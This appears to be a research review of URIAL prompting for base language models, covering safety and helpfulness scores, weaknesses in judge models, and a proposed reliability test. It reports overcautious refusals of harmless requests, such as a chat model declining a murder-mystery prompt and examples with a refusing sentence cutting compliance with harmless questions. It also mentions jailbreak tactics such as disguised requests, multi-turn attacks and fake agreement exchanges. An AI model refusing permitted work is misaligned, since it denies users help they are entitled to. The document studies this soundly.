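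Adding the missing sentence recovered 0.38 points at 7B, about a quarter of the loss, and 0.52 at 13B, just under half, so its absence can't be the whole cause. (The paper's text gives 0.33 for 7B, but its counts of each score give 0.38.) GPT-4 also rewrote the two harmless sample answers, and its reply to the torture question contains more practical advice, which may make a small model more forthcoming.

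The averages don't show how uneven the behaviour is. With GPT-4's answers in the prompt, 90 of the 7B model's 100 answers scored either 1 or 5. A user who sent it dangerous requests would get a completely safe reply more than half the time and a clearly unsafe one about a third of the time.

The 70B model hardly needs the refusal example. It still scored 4.88 for safety in Lin and colleagues' tests with the one-example version of URIAL, which shows no refusal, presumably because the system prompt forbids harmful content. In Huang and colleagues' tests with the instruction and Markdown but no examples, safety rose with model size from 3.19 to 3.78 to 4.43. With Markdown alone, it was below 2 at every size. Larger models therefore seem to follow a written safety rule better, but they aren't safer without one.

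More examples can close the safety gap for a small model. Lin and colleagues raised Llama 2 7B's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 by using eight examples instead of three, including one additional safety example. Huang and colleagues also got 4.97 from the same base model with three examples, but they used a different judge and the later version of URIAL that AI2 labels safer. Either change could explain why their three-example score was higher.

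### Refusing without a matching example

A base model can work out when to refuse without seeing a dangerous question paired with a refusal. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the questions from a four-example version of URIAL and kept only the answers, one of which was a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B scored about as well on just-eval-instruct as they did with the full prompt, including on safety, so they must already have been able to tell which requests the refusal suited.

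Some base models refuse requests even without examples in the prompt. The blog post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. Some of this could come from ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining data. But according to a comment under the post, Pythia 12B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only labels for the user and the assistant.

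Developers can strengthen this tendency during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models whose training text included regular reflections on safety. On a test of harmful completions, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, but only 2.92% and 1.01% against two versions trained with reflections. The same URIAL prompt could therefore produce quite different safety scores on two base models that are equally good at ordinary questions.

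### The trade-off with helpfulness

Huang and colleagues' removal experiment showed that URIAL's system prompt makes the smaller Llama 2 models more cautious but also less useful. Each cell gives the score with the examples alone, then with the system prompt added.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, plain labels | 4.17 / 5.00 | 4.70 / 4.92 | 4.99 / 5.00 |
| Safety, Markdown | 4.75 / 4.97 | 4.81 / 4.95 | 4.97 / 5.00 |
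| Helpfulness, plain labels | 4.36 / 4.25 | 4.50 / 4.46 | 4.83 / 4.84 |
| Helpfulness, Markdown | 4.29 / 4.05 | 4.45 / 4.41 | 4.88 / 4.93 |

At 70B, helpfulness rises slightly instead of falling. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off shrinks as models grow. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the losses at 13B are only 0.04 points on 100 requests, and the 70B model was already so safe that the instruction could make it almost no safer.

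The helpfulness scores also come from ordinary requests, few of which sound dangerous. A better test uses harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports such a test with URIAL on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Kim and Kim added two safety examples to the prompt and wrote three versions of the answers: only a refusing sentence, only the reasons for not helping, or both.

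The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with. Each cell covers two sets of questions. A good model would have low numbers in the harmful columns and high numbers in the harmless ones.

| Safety answers contain | Llama, harmful | Llama, harmless | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing sentence | 6 / 1 | 58 / 65 | 0 / 1 | 52 / 53 |
| Reasons | 6 / 6 | 81 / 84 | 0 / 4 | 72 / 68 |
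| Both | 4 / 3 | 52 / 65 | 0 / 4 | 49 / 48 |

When the examples included a refusing sentence, the models failed to answer between 35% and 52% of the harmless questions properly. The judge counted partial refusals and overcautious answers as failures. When the examples gave only reasons, the failure rate fell to between 16% and 32%, and compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or less. Kim and Kim found the same pattern when they fine-tuned base models on the three kinds of answer. They suggest that a stock refusal teaches a model to react to alarming words, whereas reasons teach it to focus on what the user wants.

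This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose 7B and 13B models became safer when the refusing sentence was restored. But Kim and Kim used newer base models and more safety examples, and their reasons state the danger in the request, while GPT-4's reply to the torture question reads more like relationship advice. A refusing sentence may help a weak model given a single safety example but hurt a stronger model given several. Running both sets of prompts on both generations of models would test this.

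Fine-tuned models have the same problem. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B Chat the murder-mystery request that the prompted base model had answered, the chat model declined, saying that murder mysteries might cause harm. This is one case, chosen to make a point, but it suggests that the chat model's perfect safety score of 5.00 came with some needless refusal.

### When nonsense counts as safe

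Small models are much less safe with URIAL than medium-sized ones. In Ponce and Etchegoyhen's English tests, the two medium models averaged 4.88 for safety, while the two small ones averaged 3.37.

| Model | Bare request | URIAL | Fine-tuned counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.95 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.39 | 3.51 | 4.53 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 2.08 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 2.88 | 3.23 | 1.63 |

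Fine-tuning does not always do better at this size. The fine-tuned EuroLLM 1.7B scored 1.63, lower than the base model with no prompt, perhaps because it lacked preference training. Increasing the number of examples to 24 raised the small Llama's safety score to 4.26, but the quality of its ordinary answers fell.

In the column for bare requests, the small models oddly appear safer than the medium ones, probably because they often wrote nonsense. Lin and colleagues' instructions to their judge define a completely safe reply as one that doesn't go along with the malicious request or provide harmful details. The definition doesn't require the reply to make sense, so a few lines of unrelated code in response to a question about poison would meet it, even though the model never identified the request as dangerous.

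The same effect probably explains why Llama 2 7B scored 2.12 for safety on a bare question but 1.47 with Markdown, which made its answers more coherent and so more useful to someone with bad intentions. However, judges do not apply the rule consistently, since the mostly empty answers from Llama 2 70B scored only 1.55.

A refusal can also be incoherent. The comment under *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that Pythia 12B refused every harmful request once its prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, but that many were "incompetent refusals". A count of refusals would rank this model above most chat models.

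Judges can also make the opposite mistake. An and colleagues found that a judge model with simple instructions often misclassified replies that open with a warning, or even a refusal, and then provide the dangerous information anyway. It also struggled with replies that offer safer alternatives without refusing. When they rewrote the instructions so that the judge reasoned step by step, it correctly classified 98.33% of 120 test replies, half of which were difficult cases like these. The just-eval-instruct safety scores above do not come from this improved judge.

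These tests also use direct requests, so they don't measure resistance to a determined user, who would disguise the request, spread it over several turns or write a fake exchange in which the assistant has already agreed. Kim and Kim's Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on refusals with reasons, complied with 2% of direct harmful requests but with an average of 21% on four harder tests that included disguised requests. They did not run the harder tests on prompted base models. Anyone who controls the prompt can also delete the refusal and the safety instruction in seconds, and the model then scores below 2.

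### French and Spanish

Ponce and Etchegoyhen translated just-eval-instruct and URIAL's examples into French and Spanish using software, and people then corrected the translations. Each cell below gives the average score for the five qualities other than safety, followed by the safety score.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, bare request | 3.45 / 1.95 | 3.25 / 2.28 | 3.10 / 2.14 |
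| Llama 3.1 8B, URIAL | 3.85 / 4.79 | 3.79 / 3.69 | 3.75 / 4.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 4.62 / 4.93 | 4.47 / 4.93 | 4.45 / 4.85 |
| EuroLLM 9B, bare request | 3.78 / 2.08 | 3.13 / 2.70 | 3.06 / 2.18 |
| EuroLLM 9B, URIAL | 4.27 / 4.98 | 4.09 / 4.82 | 4.12 / 4.95 |
| EuroLLM 9B, fine-tuned | 4.29 / 5.00 | 4.46 / 4.99 | 4.43 / 4.99 |

The paper reports that average quality with URIAL falls from 4.27 in English to 3.98 across the three languages, while the fine-tuned models stay at 4.45. But 4.27 is EuroLLM's score alone. The English average across both models is 4.06, as the paper states elsewhere, and the average for Spanish and French alone is 3.94. The loss is therefore about 0.12 points, less than half the 0.29 implied by the paper's comparison. It would be smaller if the appendix's lower English score for EuroLLM, which looks like a copying mistake, were correct.

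The steady 4.45 for fine-tuned models is also misleading, because outside English the fine-tuned Llama loses 0.16 points while the fine-tuned EuroLLM gains about as much. The prompted Llama loses only 0.08, so prompting holds up slightly better than fine-tuning for this model. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning widens only for EuroLLM.

URIAL improves answers more in Spanish and French, where bare requests often produced unrequested code, than in English. It raises the average score by 0.80 points in those two languages and by 0.44 in English. It also helps the model answer in the user's language. On a five-point scale measuring this, the average for Spanish and French was 4.39 with bare requests, 4.87 with URIAL and 4.94 with fine-tuning.

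The serious failure is in Spanish safety. With URIAL, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.69, which is 1.24 points below its fine-tuned counterpart and 1.10 below its own score in English. But it scored 4.88 in French, slightly above the fine-tuned version, so leaving English can't by itself explain the drop. Ponce and Etchegoyhen do not explain it. Given how much one sentence mattered for Llama 2 7B, the wording of the translated refusal is an obvious possible cause.

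Increasing the number of Spanish examples to twelve almost eliminated the problem, raising the safety score to 4.85. (The appendix attributes this result to the 1B model, but the starting scores match those of the 8B model.) The model evidently could refuse in Spanish, but three examples weren't enough to make it do so consistently. With the extra examples, however, it kept to Spanish less reliably.

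### Basque and Hausa

For Basque, which has far less text online, Ponce and Etchegoyhen used Latxa 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on Basque.

| Latxa 3.1 8B | Five qualities | Depth | Safety | Right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 2.98 | 2.30 | 3.13 | 4.59 |
| URIAL | 3.99 | 3.55 | 4.39 | 4.89 |
| Fine-tuned counterpart | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.56 | 4.93 |

In Basque, URIAL raises answer quality by a full point and leaves a gap of 0.58 to the fine-tuned model, smaller than Llama 3.1 8B's gap in English, Spanish or French. URIAL and fine-tuning don't differ significantly in the safety or language scores, so the main weakness is again depth. The result is encouraging for a small language, but it depends on the extra training, so it doesn't show that an ordinary base model could manage Basque with three examples.

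When a model knows a language poorly, a response counted as a refusal may only mean that the model failed to engage with the request. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language, to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They call it their base model, but its developer had already fine-tuned it as an assistant. The judge counted all 500 responses as refusals but rated the language of 96.2% of them as low quality. When Lemofouet and colleagues read some of the outputs, they found that the model often failed to engage with the request. It also did poorly on 200 harmless requests, scoring 0.256 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

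Further training on 10,000 Hausa examples left the refusal rate at 100% but reduced the share of low-quality refusals to about 55%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 9.6% to 24.5%.

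## How should reliability be tested?

Like the Hausa model's perfect refusal rate, a good score on one of the common tests can be misleading.

### What the main tests measure

The 1,000 requests in just-eval-instruct comprise 420 from AlpacaEval, 300 from the LIMA test set, 80 from MT-Bench and 100 from each of two collections of malicious requests. Because half come from AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, good scores on just-eval-instruct and on either of those two tests are not independent evidence.

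For an ordinary request, the judge reads the answer once and gives all five scores together, with a short reason for each. Lin and colleagues had human reviewers check samples of these reasons, and the reviewers approved 94.1% of those they checked.

The 87.8% agreement between the judge and people who compared pairs of answers is harder to interpret, because people often saw no difference. On 100 requests, they rated URIAL and the fine-tuned model equal in 71.1% of comparisons for Mistral 7B and 75.1% for Llama 2 70B. If the 87.8% covers these comparisons and includes ties, a judge that always answered "same" would have agreed with people almost three-quarters of the time. When people had a preference, they favoured URIAL by about two to one. But for Llama 2 70B the split was 16.5% to 8.4%, and with 100 pairs, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in ten.

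MT-Bench has ten conversations in each of eight categories. If scores for single conversations have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error is about ±0.44 for a model's average over all 80 conversations and about ±1.24 for its average in one category. Most differences between categories are too small to trust, but the four-point gain in coding from Llama 2 Chat to the fine-tuned Llama 3 is large enough.

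In simplified form, AlpacaEval 2.0's correction for length assumes that the judge prefers the tested model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's on request *i* with probability

*P*ᵢ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*m* + *b* × *d*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ))),

where *m* is the difference in quality between the two models, *d*ᵢ measures how much longer the tested answer is, *b* is the judge's taste for length, and *h*ᵢ allows for the difficulty of the request. After fitting these values to the judge's choices, the software sets every *d*ᵢ to zero and averages the resulting probabilities. This removes the advantage of length but not of style. If the judge likes a friendly greeting, that preference becomes part of *m*.

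IFEval (spelled "IF-Eval" in earlier sections) needs no judge. One of its requests, listed in *IFEval labeled*, is to summarize the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. A program can check all three rules, but it doesn't check whether the summary is accurate or even about Raymond. With 541 requests and a pass rate of 30%, the margin of error is about ±4 percentage points.

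All of these tests suit the assistants of their time. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* dates tests of basic knowledge and chat style to 2022 and 2023, followed by tests of harder reasoning, tool use and, most recently, complete work tasks. A prompt could work reliably on the older tests and still fail at much of what people now want from an assistant.

### Judges that reward style

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a behavioural benchmark, describes judge models as standard practice for open-ended tasks and still supports them with the 2023 agreement figure from MT-Bench. But high average agreement doesn't rule out a consistent bias. A bias toward style matters more for URIAL than for most methods, because URIAL is meant to teach style.

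The instruction in Lin and colleagues' original prompt also closely matches the judge's criteria.

| Quality | What the judge looks for | What URIAL's instruction asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A relevant answer that solves the user's problem | As much help as safety allows |
| Clarity | Coherent, well-structured ideas | Well-structured answers |
| Factuality | Accurate information | Honesty and nothing fake |
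| Depth | Thorough detail | Detailed information |
| Engagement | A natural, human-like tone | An engaging tone |
| Safety | No harmful or unethical content | No harmful or unethical content |

This is not dishonest, since users want the same things, but URIAL may gain more on this test than on one with different criteria.

The best-known bias is towards longer answers. Lin and colleagues warned that earlier evaluations might favour longer and more polite answers. The 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench padded numbered lists with reworded copies of their own points. GPT-3.5 rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%, on a sample of only 23 answers.

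A judge's preference for longer answers can't explain URIAL's win on Llama 2 70B, where URIAL's answers averaged 171 words and the chat model's averaged 258. That preference could have helped URIAL on Mistral 7B, though, where its answers averaged 186 words and the fine-tuned model's averaged 155.

In some of the published judgments, GPT-4 rewarded form. It gave the repetitive list of murder-mystery twists 5 out of 5 on every quality and praised its "10 unique ideas". It gave the fine-tuned Mistral's wrong answer about Facebook's name 1 for helpfulness and factuality but 5 for clarity, so the answer still averaged 2.4 across the five qualities. Llama 2 Chat's refusal to suggest a twist also averaged 2.4. Lin and colleagues picked these case studies to make other points, so the cases don't show how often such judgments occur.

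The method of judging can also change which model wins. In comparisons published by AI2, apparently on AlpacaEval's 805 requests, a judge chose between URIAL and the fine-tuned model on each quality. For Mistral 7B, URIAL narrowly lost on factuality, winning 12.3% of the time and losing 14.7%. But when the judge scored answers one at a time on just-eval-instruct, URIAL led on factuality by 0.21 points. For Llama 2 7B, URIAL won the direct comparison on engagement by 42.9% to 33.0%, but its individual engagement score was slightly lower than the chat model's (4.65 against 4.70). The two tests use different requests and may use different prompts, so the method of judging may not be the only cause.

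### Two sets of scores for Llama 2

The published MT-Bench scores for Llama 2 differ widely between sources. In each cell below, the first number comes from AI2 for URIAL and from Zhao and colleagues for Llama 2 Chat. The second number comes from Huang and colleagues.

| Version | First turn | Second turn | Average | Drop in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B with URIAL | 5.75 / 4.39 | 3.91 / 2.31 | 4.83 / 3.35 | 1.48 |
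| 7B Chat | 7.14 / 6.54 | 5.91 / 4.88 | 6.53 / 5.71 | 0.82 |
| 70B with URIAL | 7.61 / 6.34 | 6.61 / 4.34 | 7.11 / 5.34 | 1.77 |
| 70B Chat | 7.37 / 6.65 | 7.03 / 5.98 | 7.20 / 6.31 | 0.89 |

The two sets lead to different conclusions about the prompted 70B model. In the first set, it scores nearly the same as its chat counterpart and 0.58 points higher than the 7B chat model. In the second set, it scores almost a point lower than its counterpart and also falls below the 7B chat model.

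A stricter judge would lower every score, and the chat models did drop by 0.8 to 0.9 points. If the judge took the same amount off the prompted models, another 0.66 points at 7B and 0.88 at 70B would need a different explanation. These are the known differences between the URIAL runs:

| | AI2 | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample questions | Probably renewable energy, a mathematics problem and frying a turkey | Renewable energy, torturing a friend and frying a turkey |
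| Temperature | 0 | 0 on just-eval-instruct, not stated for MT-Bench |
| Repetition penalty | 1.15 | Not stated |
| Precision of the 70B weights | Not stated | 4 bits |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o on just-eval-instruct, not stated for MT-Bench |

The sample questions for AI2 are inferred from the prompt that Zhao and colleagues print as URIAL. That prompt contains no refusal, and its instruction mentions mathematics, coding and role-play. It should therefore suit MT-Bench better, since the benchmark includes all three and hardly tests refusals. The effect is probably modest, though. The whole URIAL prompt raised the first-turn scores of Mistral 7B v0.2 and Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.5 to 0.7 points, so replacing one example is unlikely to lower Llama 2's score by 1.5 points.

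Decoding is a more likely cause. According to Zhao and colleagues, MT-Bench's default settings vary the temperature by topic and apply no repetition penalty. If Huang and colleagues kept those defaults, their base models' scores would have dropped more than those of their chat models, which are much less sensitive to decoding. Compression can't be the main cause, since the uncompressed 7B model also lost 1.48 points.

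The stricter judge may account for more of the prompted models' drop than the chat models' drop suggests. When Singla and colleagues reran URIAL on just-eval-instruct with a stricter version of GPT-4, the five-quality scores of prompted models fell further than those of fine-tuned ones. Compared with Lin and colleagues' results, Mistral 7B's score was 1.02 points lower with URIAL and 0.72 lower with fine-tuning. Llama 2 70B's was 0.72 lower with URIAL and 0.53 lower with fine-tuning. A stricter judge may therefore penalize prompted answers more, perhaps because it gives less credit for style. Even so, the prompted models' scores fell only about 1.4 times as much as the fine-tuned models' on just-eval-instruct, compared with 1.8 to 2 times as much in the MT-Bench results.

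Huang and colleagues could settle much of this with little effort by using their own judge to score the MT-Bench outputs of all three Llama 2 sizes, which AI2's *URIAL-Bench* makes public. If the 70B outputs got about 5.3, the judge would explain the whole difference. If they got about 6.2, the judge would have lowered their score by as much as it lowered the chat models' scores, and the rest of the difference would come from how the two groups generated their answers. To measure the judge's strictness separately, they could rescore the answers of 34 chat models, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench* provides with GPT-4's original ratings.

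### Equal averages, different failures

An average score would not be a good measure of reliability even with a perfect judge. Suppose two systems each answer ten requests, scored from 1 to 5. System A always gives a passable answer worth 4.2, about what Llama 2 7B scores with URIAL. System B also averages 4.2, but it gives eight excellent answers worth 5 and two empty ones worth 1.

| | System A | System B |
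|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Lowest score | 4.2 | 1 |
| Empty answers | 0% | 20% |
| Chance of five answers in a row with none empty | 100% | 33% |

Most people would prefer A as an everyday assistant. A developer might prefer B, because software can detect an empty answer and send the request to another system. If A handled B's failures, the average would rise to 4.84. Asking B again would not help under greedy decoding, because it would normally produce the same empty answer. Software can also detect endless outputs easily, but it cannot easily detect fluent wrong answers.

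A developer can't tell from a single average whether to improve the answers in general or fix a specific fault, so Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted severe errors separately from the judge's scores.

### How many requests are enough?

Failure rates need more requests than average scores do, because each request gives only a yes or a no. If a model fails on a share *p* of *n* requests, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

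(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Unlike the simpler formula that most textbooks begin with, this one still gives a sensible answer when a test finds no failures.

| Observed failure rate | 100 requests | 200 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–3.7% | 0–1.9% | 0–0.4% |
| 5% | 2.2–11.2% | 2.7–9.0% | 3.8–6.5% |
| 20% | 13.3–28.9% | 15.0–26.1% | 17.6–22.6% |

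A hundred requests without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of one in 30. Comparing two prompts takes more requests. A researcher needs about 435 for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%, or somewhat fewer if both prompts get the same requests.

These intervals account only for chance in which requests were chosen. Llama 2 70B gave 161 empty answers out of 200, which gives an interval of 74% to 85%, yet adding Markdown to the same prompt apparently eliminated the failure. Another thousand requests with the original prompt would have narrowed the interval without revealing this effect, so researchers have to test more prompts to learn how reliable a model is across them.

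The requests also need to resemble real use. Half of the 200 requests in that experiment were dangerous, a far larger share than most assistants receive. If models fail at different rates on dangerous requests and other requests, the overall failure rate would not match what ordinary users see.

### A better test

A test that avoids these problems could run as follows:

1. Choose at least three sizes from one family of base models, preferably trained on the same data, and store their weights at the same precision. If the largest only fits in 4 bits, compress the others too.
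2. Write three prompt formats and three sets of examples before looking at any results, and combine them into nine configurations. Include at least one plain format and one set of examples that someone other than the prompt's designer wrote.
3. Use the same decoding settings and token limit throughout, and publish them with the end marker for each format. Repeat a few configurations with a different temperature and repetition penalty.
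4. Give every configuration the same 200 requests, including follow-up questions and rules that a program can check. Use none of the requests that helped to develop the prompts.
5. Save the full output, the answer left after the cut, and the reason the output stopped.
6. Count empty answers, endless outputs and repeated prompts with a program before any judge sees the answers. Have people read a sample to look for other kinds of failure.
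7. Have two judge models score the usable answers, and report the failure rate beside the average.
8. For each size, report the mean across the nine configurations and the result of the worst one.

Running 200 requests in nine configurations at each of three model sizes produces 5,400 outputs. Judging them is a lot of work, but far less than training a model, and counting the unusable outputs in step 6 doesn't require a judge.

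The worst configuration needs a second run on fresh requests, ideally about 1,000, because its first result will make it look worse than it is. If all nine configurations had a true failure rate of 5%, the worst of them would show about 7% on 200 requests by chance.

Scoring only the usable answers creates a similar problem. A model that fails on the hardest requests would get a higher average because those requests would be excluded. Researchers can correct for this by also reporting an average that scores each unusable output as 1, or by comparing models only on requests that all of them answered.

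A researcher could separate style from content by having another model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before the judge sees it. If URIAL's lead disappeared, that would mean the judge had mostly been rewarding style. The rewriting model might also correct mistakes, so people would have to compare some of the rewritten answers with the originals. Short factual questions with known answers would be a second check, as long as the scoring program searches the whole answer and not just the first sentence.

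The safety part should include conversations as well as single requests. *Pressure Reveals Character* uses multi-turn scenarios because recent work has found that attacks spread over a conversation succeed more often. The judges would need to report separately whether an answer was harmful and whether it made sense, so that nonsense does not count as a refusal.

Saving the outputs lets other people check results without rerunning the models. In AI2's public files, for example, Llama 2 7B's answers to the 80 MT-Bench conversations take up 281 kB, while Llama 2 70B's answers to the same conversations take up 209 kB. Anyone can open the files to see why. The smaller model may have written about 75 more words per answer, or a handful of its outputs may have run on without stopping.

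If larger models are more reliable, such a test should show that the failure rate in the worst configuration and the spread between configurations both fall as model size increases, provided the requests are hard enough to keep every model's scores well below 5. Running the fine-tuned counterparts on the same requests would show how many of the failures are specific to prompting.
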